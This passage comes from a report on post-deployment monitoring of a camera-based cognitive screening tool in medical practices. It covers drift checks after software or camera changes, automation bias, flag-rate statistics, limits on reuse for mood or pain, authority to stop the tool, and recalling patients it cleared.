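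| Software update | Share of patients flagged jumps | Rerun 50 stored recordings on each new version | More than two labels change: return to silent running |
| New camera or room | More "unable to assess" results | Film 30 people with the old and new cameras at once | More than two labels differ: keep the old camera |
| Reuse for mood | Care notes call a resident "content" or "sad" on the software's word | Log of who opened the emotion scores | Any care decision based on them: remove the display |
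| Reuse for pain | A pain chart cites the software | Check of pain charts against staff's own observations | One case of delayed or withheld pain relief: switch off that day |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Each decision looks reasonable, so the bias is hard to see, but a clinic can measure it by recording doctors' first impressions before they see the score. Suppose doctors change their minds to match the score 15 times in three months, and the full assessment supports their first impression in 10 of those cases. The score has made 10 decisions worse and 5 better, and the clinic should hide it. The clinic should also investigate if doctors never disagree with the software, because many of its flags will be false alarms.

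Each software update calls for a comparison of the tool's results with patients' diagnoses. Vendors may instead report how often the new version agrees with the previous one, but Goldsack and colleagues warn that errors compound when each version becomes the reference for the next. If each of four updates changes the label of a random 5% of people, about 17% will end up with a different label from the one the original, validated version would have given them. Testing each update on the 50 stored recordings avoids this if the recordings' labels come from diagnoses and never change. The recordings should come from volunteers who have agreed to let the clinic keep them.

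The share of patients flagged gives the fastest warning because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. With 25% prevalence and 80% sensitivity and specificity, the practices should expect 35 flags per 100 patients. The standard deviation is √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or 4.8 percentage points, so a month outside the range from 21 to 49 flags is very unlikely to be chance. If a new camera doubled the false alarms, the expected number of flags would rise to 50, and the practices would have about an even chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance by the end of the second. A change in the patients, such as a care home joining the practice list, could trigger the same warning.

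*Continuous Non-Invasive Assessment of Segmental Cervical Motion*, a review of tools that track neck movement, also lists unequal performance across subgroups and devices as something to monitor. The practices could compare flags and "unable to assess" results across subgroups every three months, since the monthly numbers would be too small to compare.

Rules should be strictest for using the tool to assess mood or pain, because it was never validated for either. The simplest solution is to have the vendor switch off the emotion display, so that staff see only the three results in the written intended use. If the vendor refuses, the product does not match that intended use.

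Someone must also have the authority to stop the tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and a way to retire a model, but little evidence of how organisations do these things. The practices could give this authority to one named doctor who had no part in buying the tool.

Switching the tool off does not help patients it has already misjudged. If the practices log the date, software version, camera and result of every test, they can offer a MoCA to everyone the tool has cleared since its last successful check. At 65 cleared patients a month, they would need to contact 195 people after a three-month fault and 780 after a year-long one.
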